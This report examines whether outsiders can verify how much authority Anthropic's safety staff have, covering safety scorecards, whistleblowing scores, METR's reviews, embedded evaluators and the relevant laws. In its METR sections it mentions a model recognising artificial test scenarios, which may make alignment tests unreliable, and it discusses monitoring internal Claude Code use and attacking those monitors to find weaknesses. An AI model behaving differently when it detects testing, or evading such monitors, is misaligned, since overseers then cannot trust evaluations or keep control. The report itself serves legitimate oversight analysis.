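Coxon told Axios that employees had to stay for six months before they could keep any of their stock, and that he left two months too early. He therefore had nothing to gain from Anthropic's share price. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which might profit from a rival's embarrassment, but he had criticized OpenAI just as harshly. Giving up the stock is good evidence that he was sincere, but it doesn't mean he knew more about decisions he took no part in.

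Employees who stay have the opposite incentive, and it became stronger when the shares began trading. Anthropic's market value was about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day and had fallen roughly 40%, to near $1 trillion, by 28 November. A researcher who has seen most of their savings fall that much may not want to publish bad news about a model. Staff who have pledged their stock to charity are under the same pressure, since a lower price means less money for causes they care about. Securities law gives cautious employees another reason to stay silent. News of a cancelled launch could move the share price, so company lawyers will tell anyone who knows about one to keep quiet.

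Loyalty is harder to measure. Zarkesh wrote that people whose identities are rooted in altruism find it extraordinarily uncomfortable to consider that their work may do harm, and admitted to not seeing the full extent of this bias until after leaving. A current employee, citing non-public information, wrote in an online discussion that they would have quit and spoken out years ago if they agreed with the company's critics. Outsiders can't see that information or Sharma's documents, so they can't check what reassured one insider and troubled the other.

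Leaving a company does not make former employees neutral, because people who have given up a good job have a reason to believe they were right to go. In the months after leaving, Zarkesh had hundreds of conversations with people at other AI companies, in AI safety and in the media, and wrote that these had strengthened the reservations behind the decision. The letter may therefore reflect critics' views as well as what Zarkesh saw at work.

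Most current and former employees say nothing publicly. Zarkesh observed that few people leave Anthropic, which could mean that safety staff are satisfied, are waiting for shares to vest, or expect to have more influence by staying. Some employees have left without a public argument. VKTR reported that Harsh Mehta and Behnam Neyshabur had left around the same time as Sharma to "start something new", and that Dylan Scandinaro, a former AI safety researcher at Anthropic, had joined OpenAI. Scandinaro may have left because he lost an argument at Anthropic or because OpenAI made him a better offer.

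## External scorecards

Several outside organizations grade AI companies on safety. The best-known scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Its reviewers gave Anthropic a C+ overall, the highest grade of nine companies, and a B for governance and accountability. For the governance grade, they read summaries of documents written mostly by Anthropic and judged how good the arrangements in them looked. They did not work from inside the company, so the B does not independently confirm that Anthropic's safety staff have authority.

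### How documents become a grade

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes a scorecard of AI companies. The Summer 2026 edition has 37 indicators, which are topics on which FLI collects evidence about every company, grouped into six domains. FLI's staff fill in a grading sheet for each indicator, using company policies, system cards, research papers, news reports and the companies' answers to a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts in AI research and governance then read the sheets and give letter grades in the domains they know. FLI averages the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall grade.

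FLI sets no weights for the indicators within a domain, so one reviewer may care most about a company's legal structure and another about how it treats whistleblowers. Individual grades are confidential, so an outsider can't tell whether a B means everyone chose B or some chose A and others C.

| Domain | Anthropic's grade | Indicators | What bears on safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | 6 | Nothing directly |
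| Current harms | B- | 9 | Nothing directly |
| Safety frameworks | B- | 4 | Risk governance, including who decides and who can challenge a decision |
| Existential safety | D+ | 4 | The amount of safety research the company publishes |
| Governance and accountability | B | 4 | Company structure; three indicators on whistleblowing |
| Information sharing | B+ | 10 | Nothing directly |

Outsiders can learn very little about the safety staff's authority from the overall grade, because governance makes up only a sixth of it. If the reviewers had given Anthropic an F for governance instead of a B, its overall score would have fallen from 2.66 to about 2.16 on a scale where an A is worth 4. It would still have ranked second, behind OpenAI.

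On FLI's grading scale, a B for governance means "defined governance roles and accountability measures" with minor gaps in enforcement or transparency. Whether Anthropic's gaps are minor is debatable. For example, the Responsible Scaling Policy does not specify who can remove the Responsible Scaling Officer.

The grade is also older than its publication date suggests. FLI stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, and its entry on Anthropic's company structure repeats the text from the Summer 2025 edition. The reviewers therefore graded the company before it disclosed the break-ins during its security tests and the prospectus described the founders' 50.1% of the vote. In early December, FLI's website still listed Summer 2026 as the latest edition.

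### One indicator from policy to grade

A reader can follow the risk governance indicator all the way from Anthropic's policy to the final grade.

In version 3.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from April 2026, Anthropic gives the Responsible Scaling Officer the duty to approve relevant decisions about developing and deploying models. Staff at the Future of Life Institute sorted this and other passages into six rows, on decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, oversight, culture and transparency. In the row on decision-making, they wrote that the officer approves relevant decisions and that the chief executive makes the "ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate.

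That summary leaves out that the current policy gives the final determination to the chief executive and the RSO together. Anthropic's change log lists no change to this rule since version 3.2. Whether anyone besides the chief executive must agree is an important part of the question about authority, and a reviewer who relied on this row would have got the wrong answer. The rows on decision-making and challenge also don't mention that both known holders of the RSO post have been founders.

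FLI's staff also noted that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive approved Risk Reports, but that it is unclear whether either can veto the decisions.

The reviewers read these six rows alongside the evidence for the domain's other three indicators and gave one letter grade for the whole domain. They judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed of the nine companies', citing the RSO's role, the outside reviews of Risk Reports and the third-party check on whether the company follows its procedures. No published result of that check has turned up, so on this point the reviewers credited a commitment rather than a completed audit.

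The reviewers' grades averaged a B-. FLI publishes no separate score for risk governance, let alone for decision-making. If a reviewer weighted everything in the domain equally, the row on decision-making would account for about 0.7% of Anthropic's overall grade (1/6 × 1/4 × 1/6).

The seven experts added their judgement when grading, which has some value because they know what a good framework looks like and most readers don't. But the procedure did not require anyone to watch a release decision, interview the people who test models or find out whether the RSO had ever refused anything. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are true.

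In the rows on decisions, challenge, audit, oversight and culture, FLI cites Anthropic's survey answers only once, for the names of the company's safety teams. Everything else about Anthropic in those rows comes from the RSP and the Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document on how Anthropic meets laws on frontier AI.

### Indicators that come close to authority

None of the 37 indicators measures whether safety staff can stop a release. The row on advice and challenge comes closest, but for Anthropic it lists only the RSO's duties and the rule that a complaint about the RSO must be able to reach a director.

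The reviewers wrote that it was unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of its executives. The same question applies to Anthropic, where the answer is hardly clearer. The Responsible Scaling Officer's approval duty might allow a halt, but the chief science officer, who is an executive, appears to hold that post.

A scorecard that depends on documents can penalize a company for being explicit, as FLI's treatment of OpenAI shows. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and recommends whether a model's safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice, and a board committee can then reverse their decision. FLI's report recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the group. It makes no similar recommendation to Anthropic, whose policy doesn't have a committee of safety staff make formal recommendations that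 leaders could override. But Anthropic's leaders can also depart from the advice of the people who draft its Risk Reports, so the main difference may be that OpenAI put the override in writing.

FLI's indicator on reporting culture should be more revealing because it is meant to cover what companies have done rather than what they have promised. FLI looks for retaliation cases, gagging agreements, leaks and departures linked to safety governance. Its standard of good practice includes an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear.

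The entry for Anthropic contains no such survey. It repeats the Winter 2025 text, which credits the company with renouncing non-disparagement clauses and supporting a California law that protects whistleblowers. That text also reports no known retaliation. The entry doesn't mention Mrinank Sharma's resignation, which came almost four months before FLI stopped collecting evidence. His farewell letter might not have changed anyone's grade, since he named no decision, but the indicator was designed to include evidence like his departure.

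The reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their whistleblowing policies. They did not make that criticism of Anthropic, which received the best governance grade. Its clean public record probably helped, though that is weak evidence.

### Twenty-nine scores for a whistleblowing policy

The most detailed scoring in the Index is of whistleblowing policies. FLI's staff, not the seven reviewers, scored each policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items. The table shows the averages for the three highest-scoring companies.

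| Group of items | Number of items | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and who may use them | 8 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Protection against retaliation | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Investigation | 5 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Oversight and quality of the system | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Provisions specific to AI safety | 4 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| Overall average | 29 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 |

Anthropic leads because of the last group. Its policy is about breaches of the RSP, so it gets full marks for covering breaches of a safety framework. Without those four items, Anthropic would come third, averaging 4.5 across the remaining groups, compared with about 4.8 for Google and about 5.3 for OpenAI. Either calculation is defensible, because the AI items matter more to a safety researcher who wants to know whether the policy covers their concern, while the investigation items matter more to one who has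 already filed a report.

The individual items are more useful than the average. Anthropic received 10 for an anonymous channel that lets investigators reply, which fits the account of the employee who tried the link. It received 0 for an appeal process, for monitoring retaliation after a case closes, and for publishing or tracking figures on outcomes. All three bear on whether safety staff can dissent safely.

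A zero can be misleading because FLI gives the same score to a company that lacks a safeguard and to one that hasn't disclosed it. Anthropic scored 0 on whether people who report concerns are told within three months what is happening with their case. But California requires developers to give monthly updates to employees who report certain catastrophic risks through the internal anonymous channel, so some Anthropic employees should get updates whatever the company's policy says.

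Another zero depends on how broadly the scorer read the item. FLI gave Anthropic no points for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives or directors, although it had recorded in its risk governance sheet that complaints about the RSO can go to a member of the board. The zero is defensible if the item requires a route for complaints about any executive, including the chief executive, but another scorer might have given half marks for the same rule. Neither scorer would know whether anyone had used the RSO complaint route.

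### SaferAI, the transparency index and AI Lab Watch

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk, also rates published safety frameworks, and updated its ratings in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute took the indicators for its safety frameworks domain from SaferAI, so SaferAI also uses the item on advice and challenge. That item covers whether a company has arranged for somebody to question management's decisions about risk. A high mark would confirm that the written framework provides for this. An outsider would need evidence from a particular decision to learn whether management has ever changed its mind as a result.

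Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models publishes the Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose first two editions came out in October 2023 and May 2024. It measures how much developers disclose about their models. A developer's score doesn't show how much authority its safety staff have, because a company that disclosed that they had no say over releases would deserve full marks for openness on that point.

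Zach Stein-Perlman produced AI Lab Watch largely alone, evaluating what leading companies were doing to avert catastrophic risks. He last updated it on 15 September 2025, five months before Anthropic dropped its unconditional commitment to pause, so it is now mainly useful as history. FLI still uses AI Lab Watch's list of technical safety research, with newer papers added. A long list of papers is some evidence that safety researchers have time and computing power, but a company could publish excellent research on a danger and still release a model that poses it.

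### Why three scorecards are not three confirmations

Suppose that three scorecards all credit Anthropic because its RSO must approve certain decisions. All three probably base that credit on the same sentence in the RSP, so their agreement does not show that three organizations independently checked whether Anthropic follows it. If the company ignored that sentence in practice, all three would be wrong.

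Another example with invented numbers shows how large this mistake can be. Suppose a favourable scorecard is 1.5 times as likely if safety staff have real authority as if they don't. A reader who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that they do should move to 60% after seeing one. Treating three such scorecards as independent would multiply the odds by 1.5 three times and raise the estimate to 77%. If all three depend on the same policy text, the estimate should stay close to 60%.

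The scorecards share contributors as well as sources. SaferAI gave FLI its indicators and the evidence behind its assessments, so an error in SaferAI's reading could have passed into FLI's grading sheets. The AI Whistleblower Initiative supported FLI's research on whistleblowing policies and wrote the commentary on Anthropic's policy discussed earlier, so its praise for the policy and the policy's high score in the Index are partly the same opinion. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reported Anthropic's C+ to a much larger audience but contains no separate check of the company.

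Two scorecards can still support each other on what a policy means. The RSP uses many loose terms, such as "relevant" and "major role". If two groups of experts independently interpreted one of these terms the same way, a reader could be more confident about what it means. Disagreement would be a good sign that the text is ambiguous and that the RSO has room to interpret it.

### What scorecards are good for

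A scorecard can expose a missing disclosure because every company is scored on the same items. For example, five items cover the oversight and quality of whistleblowing systems, including figures on outcomes, staff training and independent certification. Anthropic scored 0 on all five, and only Meta scored anything, for training. Someone who read only Anthropic's policy might not notice that these things were missing.

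The Future of Life Institute also compared what companies disclose about internal deployment. It found that only OpenAI had disclosed how its external tests related to internal use, and that outsiders had finished testing only after a period of broad use inside the company. Anthropic had not disclosed the equivalent by June, but outsiders who know this can ask for it.

Scorecards also allow comparison over time, but their letter grades are a crude measure of change. Anthropic received a C in the first edition in 2024, according to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post that quotes the magazine IEEE Spectrum. Its overall grade was C+ in both the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, although it dropped its commitment to pause between them. One reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the 2026 edition's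 first recommendation to Anthropic is to reverse it.

FLI also changes the indicators, reviewers and companies between editions. It added two indicators, one reviewer and one company between the winter of 2025 and the summer of 2026, so a small change in a company's score may have nothing to do with what the company did.

The best argument for scorecards is that a questionnaire can bring out unpublished information. Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy, but it described its internal one in answer to FLI's survey. FLI could score Google on the 29 items only because of that answer, which brought Google within a tenth of a point of Anthropic. Meta used the survey to disclose that it was writing a procedure for employees to report catastrophic risks. FLI's sheet lists more than ten full-time technical staff in the safety centre of Z.ai, a Chinese developer. The entry for Anthropic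 names alignment science, interpretability, the Frontier Red Team and safeguards, but gives no headcounts.

These answers are new evidence, though each company wrote its own and chose what to include. Companies can also decline to take part, and only five of eight answered the survey for the winter edition (Fortune, 2025) and five of nine in 2026. Mistral, which came last, did not reply despite repeated requests, according to NDTV, and objected that the framework did not suit its approach to developing models. FLI counts participation in the survey as one of its ten indicators for information sharing, so a company can improve its grade slightly just by answering.

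Sixteen of the survey's questions are about whistleblowing. FLI could add one asking how many times in the past year safety staff had recommended delaying or restricting a model, and how many times the company had done so. Anthropic might refuse to answer, or give a flattering number that nobody outside could check. But its employees could read the number, and some would know whether it was false.

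## Reviewers, auditors and regulators with access

The organizations that grade Anthropic from its public documents cannot check whether those documents are true. Some outside bodies have seen unpublished material at the company, and several governments now have legal powers to demand it. The kind of material they see determines how much they can establish about safety staff.

### Four kinds of access

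| Access to | What a reviewer can check | Known example at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Models | What a model can do and how it behaves | METR's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Documents | Whether an argument holds up with the redacted parts restored | METR's reviews of risk documents |
| Staff | What the people who gave advice thought, and what happened next | Interviews for METR's reviews, on other subjects |
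| Decision records | Who recommended what, on which date, and what the company did | No published review describes any |

Outside testers often get access to a model, but this reveals almost nothing about the authority of safety staff. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 on five tasks over 10 business days, under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the summary. The tests were not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in the company's policies. Even if METR had found the model dangerous, readers would not have known whether a safety team had said so first.

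Documents are more useful because a reviewer can see what the company left out of the public version. But a Risk Report presents the finished argument and may not show that a team lost a dispute. Only staff and decision records can provide direct evidence of who prevailed, and a reviewer with access to them still has to ask about it. METR interviewed key employees for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), but the review's purpose was to assess the company's case that the risk was very low.

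### When Anthropic must accept a review

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires an outsider to review a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. Redactions are significant if they prevent a reader from meaningfully judging the company's conclusions. The RSO, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can decide whether the redactions meet that standard.

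Anthropic had not concluded that any model in its February or August reports had crossed the threshold for mandatory outside review, so METR's reviews of those reports were voluntary. Outsiders may recognize a crossing before the company does. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' findings in November and thought the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Anthropic announced its own determination days later, but based it on future models. The duty to accept a review will therefore begin with the first significantly redacted Risk Report that covers such a model. The next report is due by February 2027.

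The LTBT can also request a review at any time. Mowshowitz said it had not done so for the August report and that he would, "at minimum", ask for one next time.

Anthropic selects the reviewers after consulting the board, and the trustees must approve its choice. Reviewers need expertise in dangerous capabilities and a reason to be candid. Their organization cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and neither can the people who do the review or their superiors. Those people and their superiors also cannot have a relative, partner or housemate at the company, though they can have friends there.

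As written, the publication terms require reviewers to protect confidential information but otherwise let them publish what they like, including concerns about how Anthropic behaved during the review. For example, if the company refused to let them speak to a particular researcher, they could tell the public.

The timing and the list of topics are less helpful to safety staff. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the directors and trustees receiving it and then have 30 days to comment, which is normally too late to influence approval by the chief executive and the RSO. Anthropic asks them to assess the report's information, its reasoning, its redactions and any claims they dispute, and to recommend ways of reducing risk, but it doesn't ask them whether anyone inside the company objected.

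### What METR saw, and what Anthropic changed

The best-documented review is METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6. METR received an unredacted draft on 11 February, asked more than two dozen questions and sent back its criticisms on 25 February. Anthropic revised the report by 3 March. METR then withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. One of the significant objections was that Anthropic had attributed the danger of misaligned goals mainly to reinforcement learning, although earlier training stages could plausibly produce them too.

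An outside reviewer therefore got Anthropic to improve a safety document in under three weeks. But the model had been on sale since early February, so the review didn't affect its release. METR also kept its two main objections. It thought the alignment tests might be unreliable because the model could recognize artificial scenarios, and it saw little evidence that put an upper limit on what the model could do by itself.

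METR recommended that Anthropic monitor close to 100% of its staff's use of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, instead of 10%. If Anthropic published the current figure, outsiders could tell whether it had taken the advice. METR also recommended attacking the company's monitoring systems to find their weaknesses. Two weeks later it published such an exercise, according to METR's *Featured Research*, though the work had presumably begun before the recommendation appeared.

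For the Opus 4.6 review, METR also had a draft of the Alignment Stress-Testing team's internal review. For its later review of the February Risk Report, it had another internal review. Comparing these internal criticisms with the documents Anthropic published would show which ones the company accepted. METR did not publish such a comparison, and making one was not part of its stated task.

Anthropic could have vetoed the publication of either review. It used its narrower power to redact only once, when METR reworded a minor point about how Opus 4.6 was trained. METR was free to say publicly that it was reviewing the documents, so outsiders would have noticed if a review never appeared. But METR agreed with Anthropic both times that the risk was very low, so nobody yet knows how the company would respond to a reviewer who concluded that it should withdraw a model.

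### Five employees who first disagreed

METR's access revealed something about how Anthropic treats inconvenient opinions. Anthropic wrote that none of the 16 employees in its February survey believed Opus 4.6 had met the threshold. But five of them had at first answered differently. Three thought the model could probably replace an entry-level researcher within three months if it had better software around it, and two thought this was already possible.

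Anthropic sent direct messages to five employees whose answers implied a higher risk, to ask what they meant. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the missing answer that Anthropic had counted as a negative came from one of the five. The other four eventually gave negative answers.

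METR thought that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to believe that Anthropic had pressed these five employees hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. The survey may also have nudged people toward reassuring answers. Anthropic told them in the title and opening lines that it was using the survey to help rule out a higher safety level, and in one table it asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Even the most reassuring answer available covered any probability below 50%.

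A company that questions only the alarming answers will tend to end up with fewer of them, even though it is reasonable to ask someone to explain a surprising answer and some of the five may well have misread the question. Readers of the system card already knew that five people had initially disagreed. Through its access, METR added the missing reply and the survey's wording.

METR published two versions of this review on 8 May 2026. In one it reviewed the report as it stood, and in the other it assumed Anthropic would correct the report. The expected corrections removed one significant objection and one minor one. In both versions, METR agreed with the report's conclusion, partly because of its own tests.

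### More access and more redaction

METR's deepest published investigation examined how fast research was moving at Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it had access to data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

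Readers can check very little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In a post that ETV Bharat reproduces, Sam McCandlish conceded that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

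Anthropic would find it harder to use this defence to conceal a dispute about a release, because a sentence such as "the head of safeguards asked for two more weeks and did not get them" would not help a competitor train a model. The redactions show that Anthropic will withhold technical evidence, but a reviewer might still be able to report on authority.

METR's investigation may also have influenced Anthropic. METR published it on 5 November, five days before Anthropic told investors about the threshold. Anthropic could have been preparing the announcement anyway, since McCandlish promised on the day of METR's report to explain where the company stood against the policy. Either way, METR gave the public an independent estimate of the pace of research before Anthropic announced its own determination.

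In a companion review of the August Risk Report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. Neither publication identifies who inside Anthropic argued for or against the company's earlier position.

### Embedded evaluators

Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to a more permanent form of access on 12 September 2026 in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The company would host outside evaluators who would verify that it kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of models and the processes that train them. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that METR had started.

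CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access, which Anthropic was still developing.

| Level | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and evaluators can object publicly | None identified |
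| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level | METR |

Six METR employees have desks and company hardware at Anthropic, and can use roughly the same internal systems as its risk assessment teams. Anthropic has encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. They work under binding agreements, and even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects cannot see their work.

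METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. The exclusion of privileged material most limits what it can learn about the safety staff's authority. If executives ask a lawyer whether they can release a model over a researcher's objection, METR will not see the lawyer's reply and may also miss part of the argument around it. Anthropic also has more reason to involve lawyers in such decisions now that it is a listed company.

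Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices, and can require redactions only in narrow categories set beforehand. Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published, but a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. The day before the announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. These would let a safety researcher speak without a manager listening, but it is unclear from the published terms whether Anthropic agreed to them.

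SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to restrain the company. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. It takes no payment for its risk assessments, but companies including Anthropic have given it access and computing credits. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. Unlike a bank, which cannot remove its examiners, Anthropic can revoke METR's authority.

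To provide evidence, METR needs to see who gave what advice and be free to report it. It doesn't need the power to stop a release, which SE Gyges correctly says it lacks. The October terms, which Anthropic announced a month after this criticism, give METR much of the access and freedom it needs. The remaining weakness is that Anthropic chose METR and could choose someone else.

METR has promised to describe the scope and limits of its access in its report, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. No publication describing what the embedded team has learned could be found by early December, apart from reviews of sections of the Risk Report. METR's November investigation of research speed came from an earlier, separate project. SecureBio had published a pilot review of an earlier Risk Report and was reviewing the August report's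 chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic was also working with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, and was in early talks with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### What the law makes public

Regulators can demand some information that Anthropic would prefer to keep private, but much of what they receive stays with them.

| Law | What reaches the public | What goes only to the regulator |
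|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The developer's safety framework and a report on each new frontier model; from 2027, yearly totals on incidents and whistleblower reports | Individual incident reports; summaries of risk assessments on internal use |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce major risks | The full framework and model reports; serious incident reports; documents it requests |
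| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A safety framework and model reports similar to California's | Incident reports, normally within 72 hours |

California's law is the most relevant because its whistleblower rules cover almost exactly the safety staff: employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Anthropic may not retaliate against them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person in the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and regularly brief its officers and directors on the reports it receives.

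A researcher whom executives had overruled could therefore give the attorney general the first-hand account that outsiders lack, if the danger was serious enough. The public would get only anonymized totals, which probably wouldn't reveal whether any complaints came from Anthropic.

SB 53 also requires a large developer to publish its internal governance practices, and bans materially false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk or follows its framework. Unlike securities law, the ban applies even if investors would not care about the statement. If Anthropic wrote that a safety team had to approve each release and then ignored the team, it could be liable. Embarrassment is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine, which is at most $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every 12 minutes in the first nine months of 2026.

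The European rules come closer to requiring developers to explain how they made a decision. Anthropic signed the EU's code of practice in 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties since August 2026. Under the code, a developer sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each of its most capable models. The developer must explain in the report why it considers the risks acceptable and how it decided to proceed, including whether outsiders' input informed the decision. The AI Office could then ask what Anthropic's own safety staff had recommended. It can demand documents but must protect confidential information.

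Under the code, developers should also put a senior person who does not run research or product development in charge of supporting and monitoring risk management. Jared Kaplan would fit that rule badly, since he is both RSO and an overseer of new models. Anthropic may have given the European role to somebody else, and the AI Office should know to whom. The code treats anonymous staff surveys and active use of internal reporting channels as signs of a healthy risk culture, so the AI Office may eventually have better evidence on dissent than any public scorecard provides.

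New York's law follows California's closely, and outsiders will probably learn little more about safety staff from it. It appears to have no equivalent of California's protections for safety employees. Its fines rise to $3 million for repeated violations.

Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. An auditor might examine records that no published review has covered. But the auditor may check only whether the company followed its own procedures. How much outsiders learn will depend on whether they can read the auditor's findings or only a statement that the audit took place.

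### The White House accord and the Federal Trade Commission

Anthropic and five other technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, pledging to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Anthropic mentioned the pledge when it announced METR's access, so it may regard that access as satisfying both promises. No audit published under the accord could be found by early December.

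The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can compel companies to hand over emails and memos, and can make their employees testify. On 30 September one of its officials confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. The FTC could therefore find out whether a company's executives had dismissed a safety team's warning, particularly if it suspected that the company had misled customers about its precautions.

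The FTC normally keeps such material confidential unless it brings a case, reaches a settlement or publishes a study. It had published no findings by early December, and officials have not said whether the inquiry covers decisions about releases. FTC investigations often take years, so outsiders can't infer anything from the silence.

### A question nobody has to ask

None of these arrangements requires anyone to find out how often Anthropic overruled its safety staff. METR's embedded team has the best opportunity to do so, but it could miss these cases because its task is to verify commitments. No safety team has a right of approval under the Responsible Scaling Policy, so executives who reject a team's advice break no commitment. An evaluator could therefore confirm that Anthropic had followed every rule even if executives had rejected all of the safety staff's advice that year.

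To measure the authority of safety staff, METR would have to ask for a list of every written recommendation they made to delay, restrict or cancel a model, with the company's response to each. It could publish the totals without revealing anything about how the models work. It would also need to interview staff privately, because those who expect to be overruled may never put a recommendation in writing.

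A small sample of decisions would not be enough. Suppose Anthropic made 30 important decisions in a year and overruled its safety staff in three. A reviewer who examined five of the 30 at random would have a 57% chance of missing all three. Examining 15 would reduce that chance to about 11%. If Anthropic chose which five to show, the reviewer might learn nothing about the other 25.
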